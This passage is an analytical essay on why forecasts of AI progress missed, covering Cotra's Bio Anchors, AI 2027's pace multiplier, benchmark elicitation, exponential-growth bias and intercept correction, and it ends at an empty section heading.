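The measured figure of 3.0 is uncertain too. Crox warns that it rests on few data points, combines different tests and can't separate better algorithms from better training data. But even if algorithms had improved only twofold a year, Cotra's assumed rate would still have been much too low.

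### How wrong would the finish line have to be?

From GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to a requirement of about 10³⁵ is twelve orders of magnitude, or twelve tenfold increases. At a steady rate, the time to cover that distance is

wait = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

At the assumed rate of 3.6 times a year, this gives 21.6 years. At 10.7 times a year, it gives 11.7 years, so the error in the rate makes the wait 9.9 years too long. To add 9.9 years at the assumed rate, an error in the distance would have to be 5.5 orders of magnitude, which means overestimating the requirement by a factor of about 300,000.

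The comparison depends on which assumed rate is used. For the online version of Davidson's model, Crox gives an assumed growth rate of 2.5 times a year, against a measured 12. The wait is 30 years at the assumed rate and 11 at the measured one, and an error in the distance would have to be 7.6 orders of magnitude to change the wait by as much. The 2.5 figure also fits Cotra's median better than 3.6 times a year does, since it points to 2050, 30 years from 2020, rather than about 2042.

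An overestimate of 300,000 times is plausible given how widely Cotra's anchors vary. The lowest and highest are 13 orders of magnitude apart. The short-horizon and long-horizon versions of the neural network anchor are five apart, which at the assumed rate shifts the forecast by nine years, almost as much as the error in growth. Alexander argues that the choice among the three horizon lengths matters little compared with algorithmic progress. That is true of the model's result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. Keeping only the anchor Alexander finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. The choice would have mattered, however, to somebody who relied on the long-horizon anchor alone.

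Faster growth also means that a mistake about the compute requirement shifts the forecast date by fewer years. At the assumed rate, effective compute would reach the lowest anchor in 2029 and the highest in 2052. At the measured rate, it would reach them in 2025 and 2037.

### What Crox's rerun changed

With the new data, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. Alexander attributes this to correcting the growth rates, and concludes that fixing algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close to current views.

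Crox changed both the growth rates and the compute requirement in the online model, which originally reached full automation around 2040. Using Epoch AI's growth rates, with some cautious assumptions, moved the date to late 2034. Cutting the requirement alone, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for other scenarios. Crox estimated that the growth rates accounted for about half of the change.

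The second correction was made because AI could already do more than Davidson's model predicted for the amount of computation used in training. In that model, automating 1% of tasks takes a millionth of the computation that full automation does, so if full automation needed 10³⁶ FLOP, automating 1% would need 10³⁰. Crox judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, although they were trained on about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, a thousandth of that amount.

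This is an error about the end point if progress is measured in computation. It is closer to an error about the starting level if we look at what AI can do, because Davidson's model had the right amount of computation but too low an estimate of what it could achieve. The 2.5% is also far less certain than the growth rates. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and admitted that the figure was hard to base on data.

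### Yudkowsky, nostalgebraist and other critics

Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how quickly people learn to design AI, and how much computing power AGI needs at each stage of that learning. Only the first can be read off a graph, he argued, and not knowing either of the others ruins the forecast. Crox's comparison largely supports him on the first two, since Cotra was close on computing power and badly wrong about algorithms.

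Yudkowsky also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such change had arrived by early 2026 and that AI had continued to improve with computation much as Cotra assumed. He considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to count, and says they affected a quantity Cotra wasn't tracking. His dismissal of them is debatable, since the speed-up in Epoch AI's capabilities index came with these models, and much of their advantage comes from computation they use while answering, which a model that counts only training computation leaves out.

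Alexander gives Yudkowsky more credit for a simpler argument. If deep learning would not produce AGI until the 2050s, the many people looking for a better method would probably find one sooner. So AGI would probably arrive earlier than Cotra forecast, whether through deep learning or another method. Yudkowsky offered few dates, though he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

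The blogger nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If it does, computation will eventually be cheap enough even to rerun evolution. Alexander thinks this misses the point, since the model is still needed to estimate when there will be enough computation, and AI now seems likely to reach that point before chips stop improving. The input that proved wrong was the forecast for algorithms, which nostalgebraist had noted in passing rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

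Others had noticed the same weakness. Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also criticized her for entering algorithmic progress and the price of computation as single numbers instead of ranges. This made the model too confident, and it gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. An admiring reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* thought that its estimate of the requirement was substantially too high and that the requirement might fall faster than Cotra projected. Crox later corrected both errors.

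Nobody can check the compute requirement itself until AI becomes transformative and we can see how much computation that took. Alexander finds that the anchors match how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go, but this is an impression. At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP around 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed yet. That anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a weight of 5%. The other anchors remain untested, and her average could still be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

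### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Numerical predictions and a model of when AI would match the best programmers accompanied the story. None of its authors considered the story their median forecast. Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder. AI could therefore progress more slowly than in the story, and the authors' own forecasts could still be right.

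The group grades the story with a pace multiplier, the observed speed of progress divided by the speed that AI 2027 predicted. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast as predicted. At 0.65, a milestone that the story places 21 months after publication would take 32 months.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaged across categories of prediction. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the group didn't want that subject to dominate. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas leading companies in the AI 2027 scenario were worth that much in June.

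In August 2026 the group graded the story again and arrived at 70% to 90%. Progress had sped up by then, but the group had also changed what it counted. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, some of which had gone badly, and it graded AI's usefulness inside companies separately from that of public models. The biggest miss was now on a survey of public attention to AI, which doesn't measure capability. The two grades therefore can't show how much the pace rose between February and August.

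### A rate error on SWE-bench, a level error on uplift

Using the pace multiplier means assuming that the forecast started from the right level, which is reasonable for SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 started from 72%, the record at the time, and predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Measured in log-odds, the actual gain was about a sixth of the predicted gain. Since the starting level was right, the whole miss was an error in the rate of progress.

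The lead time was only a few months, so much depended on which models companies happened to release that summer. But respondents to the AI Digest survey also expected too much progress on this benchmark over the whole of 2025, so AI 2027 was not unusual in overestimating it.

AI 2027 overestimated uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 2 means that people with AI do the same work twice as fast. AI 2027 predicted that uplift in AI software research would reach 1.9 by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project found that uplift was lower than predicted, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its new estimates for the end of 2025 were about the same as its original estimates for the start of that year.

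Suppose, for example, that the forecasters thought uplift was 1.3 at the start of the year and predicted 1.5 by the end, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Measured from the assumed start, AI made no progress and the multiplier is 0. Measured from the true start, the gain matched the prediction and the multiplier is 1. Using the assumed start therefore makes an error in the starting level alone look like an error in the rate. The group accepts that "pace" describes this measure poorly.

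Uplift in early 2025 was easy to get wrong because nobody had measured it well. The first good evidence came after AI 2027 was published, from a METR trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI tools on each task. The developers took longer with the tools, so the measured uplift was below 1.

Later estimates of how much AI sped up programmers in 2026 range from 4% to 300%. A newer METR study found a speed-up of 4% to 20%, but METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. In early 2026 Anthropic's technical staff reported a median speed-up of 100% for coding, with individual answers ranging from 30% to 700%. In a survey that April, the average was 300%. People's impressions of their own speed are unreliable, and employees of an AI company may overstate how much its product helps.

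A speed-up in coding also overstates the speed-up in research as a whole, which is what AI 2027 predicted. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI doubles its speed, the whole job goes only a third faster. Experiments must also wait for computers. Greenblatt privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for all labor in AI research. Despite these problems, the AI Futures Project now gives uplift the most weight in its forecasts, partly because the uplift needed for full coding automation is clearer than the time horizon needed.

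### The wrong curve on the graph

How accurate the time-horizon forecast was depends on which version is graded. The AI 2027 website showed a graph of the 80% time horizon rising ever more steeply toward a superhuman coder in March 2027. The model had not produced this curve, but readers thought it had, and members of the AI 2027 group posted comparisons of new results with it.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal found the discrepancy while examining the model's code in mid-2025. According to the caption on one version of the graph, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The first version also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes when METR had measured 15, which made the latest starting level one doubling too high. Lifland then plotted the model's trajectories that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the published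 curve didn't represent them.

According to the AI Futures Project, by the end of 2025 the measured 80% horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The model's forecast was therefore accurate, but the curve that most people saw was about 50% too fast.

### A forecast in which the starting level hardly mattered

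titotal's main criticism was of the model's structure. Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic gave about 40% of the probability each to steady doubling and to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings on the second curve is

time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The first ten doublings take 29 months and the next ten take only 10 more. The total never exceeds 45 months, no matter how many doublings follow, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point.

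On such a curve, an error in the starting level barely changes the forecast. If the horizon had been 7.5 minutes instead of 15, AI would have reached the level of the tenth doubling less than two months later. One reader set the initial horizon in the code to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times too short, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. Changing the first doubling time from 4.5 months to 7 would have a far larger effect, moving the limit from 45 months to 70.

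titotal thought the authors had given little reason to prefer this curve. They had treated the 10% as certain, although the result depended heavily on it. titotal fitted METR's data with another accelerating curve that matched the past just as well, but it predicted a horizon of a few months in 2030 where the first predicted infinity. The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up research. Run backward, that part implied much slower progress in 2022 than the authors' own estimates did. And although they had fitted a curve to scores on the RE-Bench engineering tasks, the simulation used dates that they had chosen by judgment.

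Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes and promised to correct or explain several of them. He and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo rejected titotal's larger conclusion, arguing that forecasters have to estimate important effects even without good data, because leaving them out is also an assumption, and usually a worse one. They found it plausible that doublings get easier, since somebody who can handle a 100-year project probably needs to learn little more to handle a 1,000-year one. titotal doubted that this would hold for AI, which has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Lifland's revised model moved the median to 2029 or 2030 but still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He thought the chance would be above 10% even without any built-in acceleration.

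AI 2027 had the right starting level for time horizons, and its rate looked right for the first year, but how quickly it expected that rate to increase is now in doubt. Its trajectory, which AI was matching at the end of 2025, reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. That is 8.9 doublings from 15 minutes. The earlier estimates for the same date, 3.7 to 15.6 hours, imply only 3.9 to 6.0 doublings. Those estimates are rough, but even the highest is well below the trajectory.

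## Why do forecasters misjudge the level or the rate?

Forecasters underestimate AI's starting level mainly because companies haven't released their best systems or because testers haven't tested them fairly. They underestimate the rate of progress mainly because they expect a recent speed-up to fade or because they measure progress on a scale where a steady trend isn't a straight line. Most of these causes can also make a forecast too high. A cause that only makes forecasts too low can't explain why people expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified.

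### The lag between a model and its score

A forecaster's starting figure can be out of date because a company has a better model it hasn't released, testers haven't yet evaluated a released model, or the forecaster missed the latest result. For these reasons, METR's chart lacked o3 and GPT-5.2 for a time, and the LEAP panel's baseline became outdated.

These delays add up. Suppose the best model spends four months unreleased and another month untested, and the forecaster's figure is two months old. The forecaster is then seven months behind. If time horizons double every four months, the forecast's starting level is too low by a factor of 3.4.

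Even models with the same name can differ in capability. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. AISI's first report covered the older version, so anyone who relied on that report was starting from the older version's level.

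Delays in releasing and testing models make forecasts too low only if the forecaster treats an old figure as current. If a question counts only released and tested models, its outcome also lags behind the best systems. If that lag is the same when the forecast is made and when the question resolves, it doesn't bias the forecast. Slow testing can also make a forecast look too high by lowering the recorded outcome, as it may have done for RE-Bench in 2025.

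### Weak elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, show how much a forecast can depend on elicitation. They fitted a straight line to predict models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, from their release dates. They then fitted an S-curve to predict benchmark scores from those ratings. For the low-elicitation forecast, they tested models using a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, limited to 50 messages. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best public results.

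| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast | Record at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

(Their list of contributions gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference of 1.21 in log-odds. Adding that difference to the low-elicitation forecast of 54% gives 80%, almost exactly the record. So if someone had used 54% to predict the record, nearly all of the miss would have been a level error. Pimpale and colleagues meant the 54% only as a conservative estimate for models that people use without much tuning. They forecast that AI would solve 90% of the benchmark around March 2026 with strong elicitation and in January 2028 without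 it, a gap of almost two years.

The high-elicitation forecast was a little too high for SWE-bench and much too low for Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that their two Cybench forecasts were close together because few people had tried hard to get good results on that benchmark. If so, even the "high" forecast started from weak elicitation. They also warn that their forecasts didn't account for reasoning models.

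Later tests measured how much a larger computing budget helps an unchanged model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks and reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests. Evaluators typically allow about 64,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million. They also let models replace earlier work with a summary when space ran short, and submit more than one answer.

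Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and a set of command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual token budgets, though scores on some other benchmarks rose less. The Decoder reports that success rates on software tasks rose about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks needed more than ten million tokens.

Some of these gains came from help that a user often couldn't give. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and let it try up to 999 times. This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. A forecaster who took those scores as the starting level for ordinary use would overestimate that level.

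Small token budgets distort results most on long tasks, which run out of tokens first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, performance improved by a similar amount, with no sign of a plateau.

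Weak elicitation can also cause a rate error. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can understate their abilities more than those of older models. If a larger budget would double an old model's odds of success and quadruple a new model's, someone who sees only the small-budget scores will miss a doubling of the odds between the two models.

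Forecasts can be wrong because the baseline and the outcome come from tests that are not equally thorough. In most such cases, the first test is casual and the later one is well funded, which makes forecasts too low. On FrontierMath in 2025, the baseline came from the more thorough test.

A low estimate of the level may also result more from the type of task than from poor elicitation. A forecaster at Redwood Research had expected time horizons to be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, but by March 2026 estimated that they were around 20 times longer. The first estimate was too low by 2.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the 2025 pace. Better prompts and better software for coordinating agents explained part of the surprise. Before the forecaster improved them, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a long assignment. But the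 forecaster attributes most of the gap to the tasks themselves, because an agent that can write its own tests can keep correcting its mistakes.

### When every model scores zero

A score of zero gives a forecaster no usable starting level. It has no finite value in log-odds and is compatible with a wide range of abilities. A model that fails all 15 problems on a test could still have a true success rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

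Partial credit can help show progress earlier. For example, AISI counts how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes, so it could track progress before any model finished the whole attack.

When a test gives no partial credit, extending past results can produce absurd dates. Erdil argued in March 2025 that AI would have scored very poorly on good tests of remote work or robotics, if such tests had existed, and that a straight line through those scores might have put mastery decades or even centuries away.

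Erdil sees a similar problem in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He roughly reproduces the figure from its inputs. Language models could affect about 20% of work, automating 23% of that work would be profitable, and automation would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. Together these give a gain of about 0.8%. The inputs are based on what AI could do at the time, so the estimate leaves out any task that AI learns to do during the decade.

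For such tasks, Erdil starts from the computation needed to discover an algorithm as good as the brain's. His lower limit is all the computation used so far, between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and his upper limit is 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He treats every order of magnitude in between as equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, giving a chance of up to 20% of discovering such an algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong. This method needs no benchmark score, but its result depends heavily on the upper limit.

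Floor effects can make forecasts too high as well as too low. When scores are near zero, forecasters have no trend to extend, so they have to guess how hard the task is, and they can underestimate it. For example, the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about how soon AI would fold laundry.

### Underestimating exponential growth

People who extend exponential growth by intuition usually underestimate it by a wide margin. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people five successive values of a growing quantity, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue the series. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

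Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the error with a simple formula. If the quantity really multiplies by e^b at each step, people answer as though it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

Here α reflects a general willingness to name large numbers and is usually close to 1, while β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph instead. In the series above, b is 1. The correct value five steps after 148 is 22,026, but someone with α = 1 and β = 0.20 would answer about 400.

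In one experiment, people extrapolated exponential growth less accurately when they saw more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 students the same growth using three, five or seven values. Students who saw three values gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, perhaps because closely spaced values differ less from each other. Frequent small model releases might make the pace of AI progress harder to see in the same way, though these experiments didn't test forecasts of AI.

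*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls a seminal and still widely cited study in this field "seriously flawed". That study seems to be the 1975 experiment, so the later studies are safer evidence.

Several of these studies used the Covid-19 pandemic. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, showed online participants three weeks of real case counts from unnamed countries and paid extra for predictions within 5% of the truth. The predictions curved upward, but far less than the real counts did. For an early stage of the outbreak, the median prediction two weeks ahead was 1,081 cases, while the actual average was 9,189. For a later stage, the median prediction was 18,000 and the actual average was 55,934.

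The way a growth rate is stated greatly affects people's estimates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, students estimated how much a disease would spread in 30 days, starting from 974 cases. One group saw daily growth rates and the other saw nearly equivalent doubling times.

| Growth as stated | Median answer | Correct answer | Doublings in the median answer | Actual doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
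| 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 3.9 | 3.75 |
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 8.0 | 10 |

The scale of a graph also affects how well people extrapolate from it. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. On a logarithmic scale, their estimates were about right for the slowest-growing epidemic. They underestimated most on an ordinary scale with room for a much larger outbreak. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately and with little bias.

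The same bias can make people misjudge the level. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. People who follow AI casually may similarly underestimate its current level.

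This bias probably explains less about expert forecasts. The students in the 1970s had 20 or 30 seconds for each problem, while an AI forecaster can use a calculator and a logarithmic graph. The LEAP experts' time-horizon forecast matched METR's original exponential trend, and the 2021 forecasts for MATH were nearly straight in log-odds. Both groups seem to have used the right kind of curve but too low a rate. Wagenaar and Timmers found the same pattern in their students, but reasonable people could equally produce it by extending a slow trend that then sped up.

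### Reading scores in percentage points

Suppose the top score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 20% in a year. A forecaster who adds ten points a year expects 30%, 40% and 50% over the next three years. If progress is instead steady in log-odds, the scores will be 36%, 56% and 74%. Todd blamed the habit of adding a fixed number of points for some of his own low forecasts.

If progress is steady in log-odds, extending a linear trend from scores above 50% gives forecasts that are too high. A score that rose from 70% to 84% in one year would reach 92% and then 96% over the next two years, but adding 14 points a year gives 98% and then an impossible 112%. Treating progress in scores as linear can therefore explain forecasts that were too high as well as ones that were too low.

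Thinking in percentage points may have contributed to the overshoot on SWE-bench Verified. Another gain of as many percentage points as o3's would have raised the record to 88%, the median forecast for the end of 2025. Another gain of the same size in log-odds would have raised it to 84%, closer to the outcome. If respondents reasoned in percentage points, that accounts for about three-fifths of their miss. Few of them explained their forecasts, so the match could be a coincidence.

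People can make the same mistake without a benchmark. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come toward human-level ability in the past 20 years, and estimated from their answers that reaching it would take another century or more. His method assumes that progress continues at the same pace rather than speeding up, so an answer of 10%, for example, would mean another 180 years.

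### Expecting fast progress to slow down

When progress has recently sped up, many forecasters expect it to fall back toward its long-run average. A forecaster at Redwood Research expected AI to improve a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 then did better than expected, which the forecaster thought could be ordinary variation. After Claude Opus 4.6 also beat expectations, the forecaster predicted faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because companies seemed likely to use much more computation for training.

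Expecting a slowdown can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster has seen doubling times of seven months over the long run and four months recently, and can't tell which will last. Averaging the two rates gives 2.4 doublings over the next year. That forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.6 if the fast trend lasts, and too high by the same factor if the slow one returns. Using only the trend that turns out to be wrong would produce an error of a factor of 2.4.

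Averaging the two trends is a sensible hedge if both are equally likely, and in 2022 Steinhardt was right to expect slower progress on MATH after Minerva's jump. But averaging biases the forecast if the forecaster keeps doing it after several results in a row have fit the faster trend better. The LEAP experts' spring 2026 forecast looks more like the biased case, since the faster trend had already lasted about two years.

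The opposite habit, reading too much into a recent jump, makes forecasts too high, as may have happened on FrontierMath after o3.

### Growth figures from one narrow source

A rate can also be wrong because it comes from a single kind of task, as Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress did. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's next estimate of the doubling time was about half that, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the new trend predicted. Over a year, task length grows 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months and 8 times if it doubles every four.

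AISI's figures come from one set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, none longer than 12 hours, each with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly always completed the longest tasks, so AISI couldn't set a tight upper limit on the models' time horizons. It also couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

Relying on a narrow source of evidence can also make a forecast too high. Redwood Research's forecaster thinks that time horizons are two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, and that AI's judgment is improving more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. If so, someone who applied the growth rate seen on easily checked software tasks to all of AI research would expect too much progress.

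### Ceilings and inflated reports

Some forecasts for 2025 were too high because forecasters overlooked the highest score achievable on a benchmark. The estimated maximum scores for the seven RE-Bench tasks average 1.82. Epoch AI found that some respondents predicted a higher score, probably without considering this limit. Flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified also made forecasts close to 100% unrealistic, but they don't explain why the median forecast was too high.

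Inflated reports of productivity raise the assumed starting level. Suppose AI multiplies staff productivity by 1.2, staff report 2, and this uplift grows by 30% a year. A forecaster who believes the staff starts almost two years ahead of reality, and every later forecast will be too high by the same factor even if the growth rate is right. AI 2027's uplift forecast had this type of error, though there is no evidence that staff reports were the reason.

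## How should a current forecast be corrected?

Forecasters should correct the starting level and the rate of progress separately, and change each only when there is evidence about it. Raising every new forecast because past ones were too low is risky. On four questions from the 2025 AI Digest survey, replacing an old baseline with a newer one improves two of the median forecasts and makes the other two worse.

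### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know when the best AI system's 50% time horizon will reach a month of work, or 167 hours. The latest published figure is METR's November estimate of about 40 hours.

The forecaster should first check whether anyone has measured a higher level than the one the forecast starts from. AI Digest told its survey respondents that the record on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contests, was 35%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but the survey's organizers didn't know this at the time. In log-odds, the gap between 35% and 45% accounts for 41% of the median forecast's miss.

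Next, the forecaster should allow for models that nobody has evaluated yet. If the best of these is two months ahead of the tested ones and horizons double every four months, the true level is about 57 hours. A forecast of what AI can do should start there, but a forecast of METR's published record should start from 40 hours, because evaluations will probably continue to lag.

The next step is to choose a rate of progress. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or 0.28 doublings a month. Its original long-run figure was seven months, or 0.14 doublings a month. The faster trend has lasted more than two years, so it deserves most of the weight. A weight of four-fifths gives an average of 0.25 doublings a month, or one every four months.

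Getting from 57 hours to 167 takes about one and a half doublings, or six months. Starting from 40 hours instead would take eight months. The forecaster also has to define the target exactly, since requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add roughly eight to ten months.

### Replacing an old baseline

The simplest way to correct someone else's forecast is to replace the old baseline and keep the growth the forecaster expected. The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion. Applying the same growth to the better baseline of $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion. The same method works for percentage scores if they are first converted to odds of success.

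| Question for the end of 2025 | Old baseline | Newer baseline | Median forecast | Corrected forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $21.8 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 94% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 91% | 40.7% |

The correction improves the forecasts for revenue and Cybench, where the survey gave every respondent an outdated figure. The corrected forecasts are still too low, because respondents also expected too little growth.

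On SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, the newer baselines came from OpenAI's announcement of o3, and about two-thirds of respondents answered after it. Many of them had already taken o3 into account in their forecasts, so the correction adds the jump in scores from o3 a second time.

On SWE-bench, the correction makes the forecast less accurate even with a different baseline. The AI Digest excluded o3's 71.7% on the grounds that it was the best of five attempts at each problem. The highest eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. Using that score as the baseline raises the forecast from 88% to 91%, which is further from the outcome.

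The respondents who answered before o3 offer a fairer test, because they actually started from the old record of 2%. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was about 11%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts this about 30% below the outcome. The 30% must be percentage points, since the AI Digest reports that o3's 24% had already exceeded the forecast. Replacing 2% with the 18.7% that o3 scored on Epoch AI's own tests raises the 11% forecast to 58%. The corrected forecast is too high, but its error in log-odds falls from 1.71 to 0.71.

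Anyone correcting a published forecast needs to know which baseline the forecasters used. Survey organizers could make this easy by asking respondents to state the current level before predicting a future one.

### Intercept correction

Economists often correct a forecasting model by adding its latest error to all its future forecasts, a method called intercept correction. If the model's last forecast of wage growth was one percentage point too low, they raise the next ones by a point. This is useful when forecasters know a model was wrong but not why.

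*Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) examines the method of adding the latest forecast error to every later forecast. This removes all of the bias if the level of the series shifted once, before the forecast date. If the trend changed as well, some bias remains.

The correction also has a cost, because the latest error includes chance as well as any real shift. Suppose the level has shifted by δ and the typical random error is σ. For a forecast one step ahead, the expected squared errors are

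without correction: δ² + σ²

with correction: 2σ²

Correcting a forecast by its latest error reduces the expected squared error only if the shift is larger than a typical random error. If nothing has shifted, the correction doubles the expected squared error one step ahead and more than doubles it further ahead. Averaging several recent errors makes the correction less noisy. If the last four errors all came after the shift, correcting by their average reduces the expected squared error once the shift exceeds half a typical random error.

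Clements and Hendry tested corrections based on recent errors, using a model of British wages, prices and unemployment fitted to pre-1980 data. The economy then changed, and the model's wage forecasts were consistently too high. The bias and scatter they report combine to give a typical error of 5.2% in forecasts of hourly earnings a year ahead. Correcting by the latest error reduced this to 4.5%, and correcting by the average of the last four errors reduced it to 3.2%. Three years ahead, correcting by the latest error raised the typical error from 9.6% to 12.6%, while correcting by the four-error average lowered it to 9.0%.

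Whether a shift has happened matters more than how the forecaster corrects the forecast. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) compared forecasts of British GDP and unemployment around the recession that began in 2008. GDP growth fell abruptly, and intercept correction cut the typical error of a simple growth model from 1.65 percentage points to 0.98. Unemployment behaved much as their model predicted, and the correction raised the typical error from 0.90 points to 1.10. They compare the method to insurance because it adds some error in ordinary times but reduces error after a break.

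A single surprising result doesn't show whether the correction is needed. Castle and colleagues point out that one unusual figure at the end of a series could be a real break, in which case the forecaster should start from the new figure, or a measurement error, in which case the forecaster should discount it. More frequent data and later revisions usually settle the question after a few periods.

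Cotra's forecast of AI time horizons is a good test case. An intercept correction after METR's February 2026 result for Claude Opus 4.6 would have multiplied all her later forecasts by 2.3. This correction treats the result as a one-off jump, which fit the November measurement well.

The correction worked there even though METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. If the true figure had been near the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the same correction would have made an accurate forecast too high by a factor of more than two.

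### When will AI automate coding?

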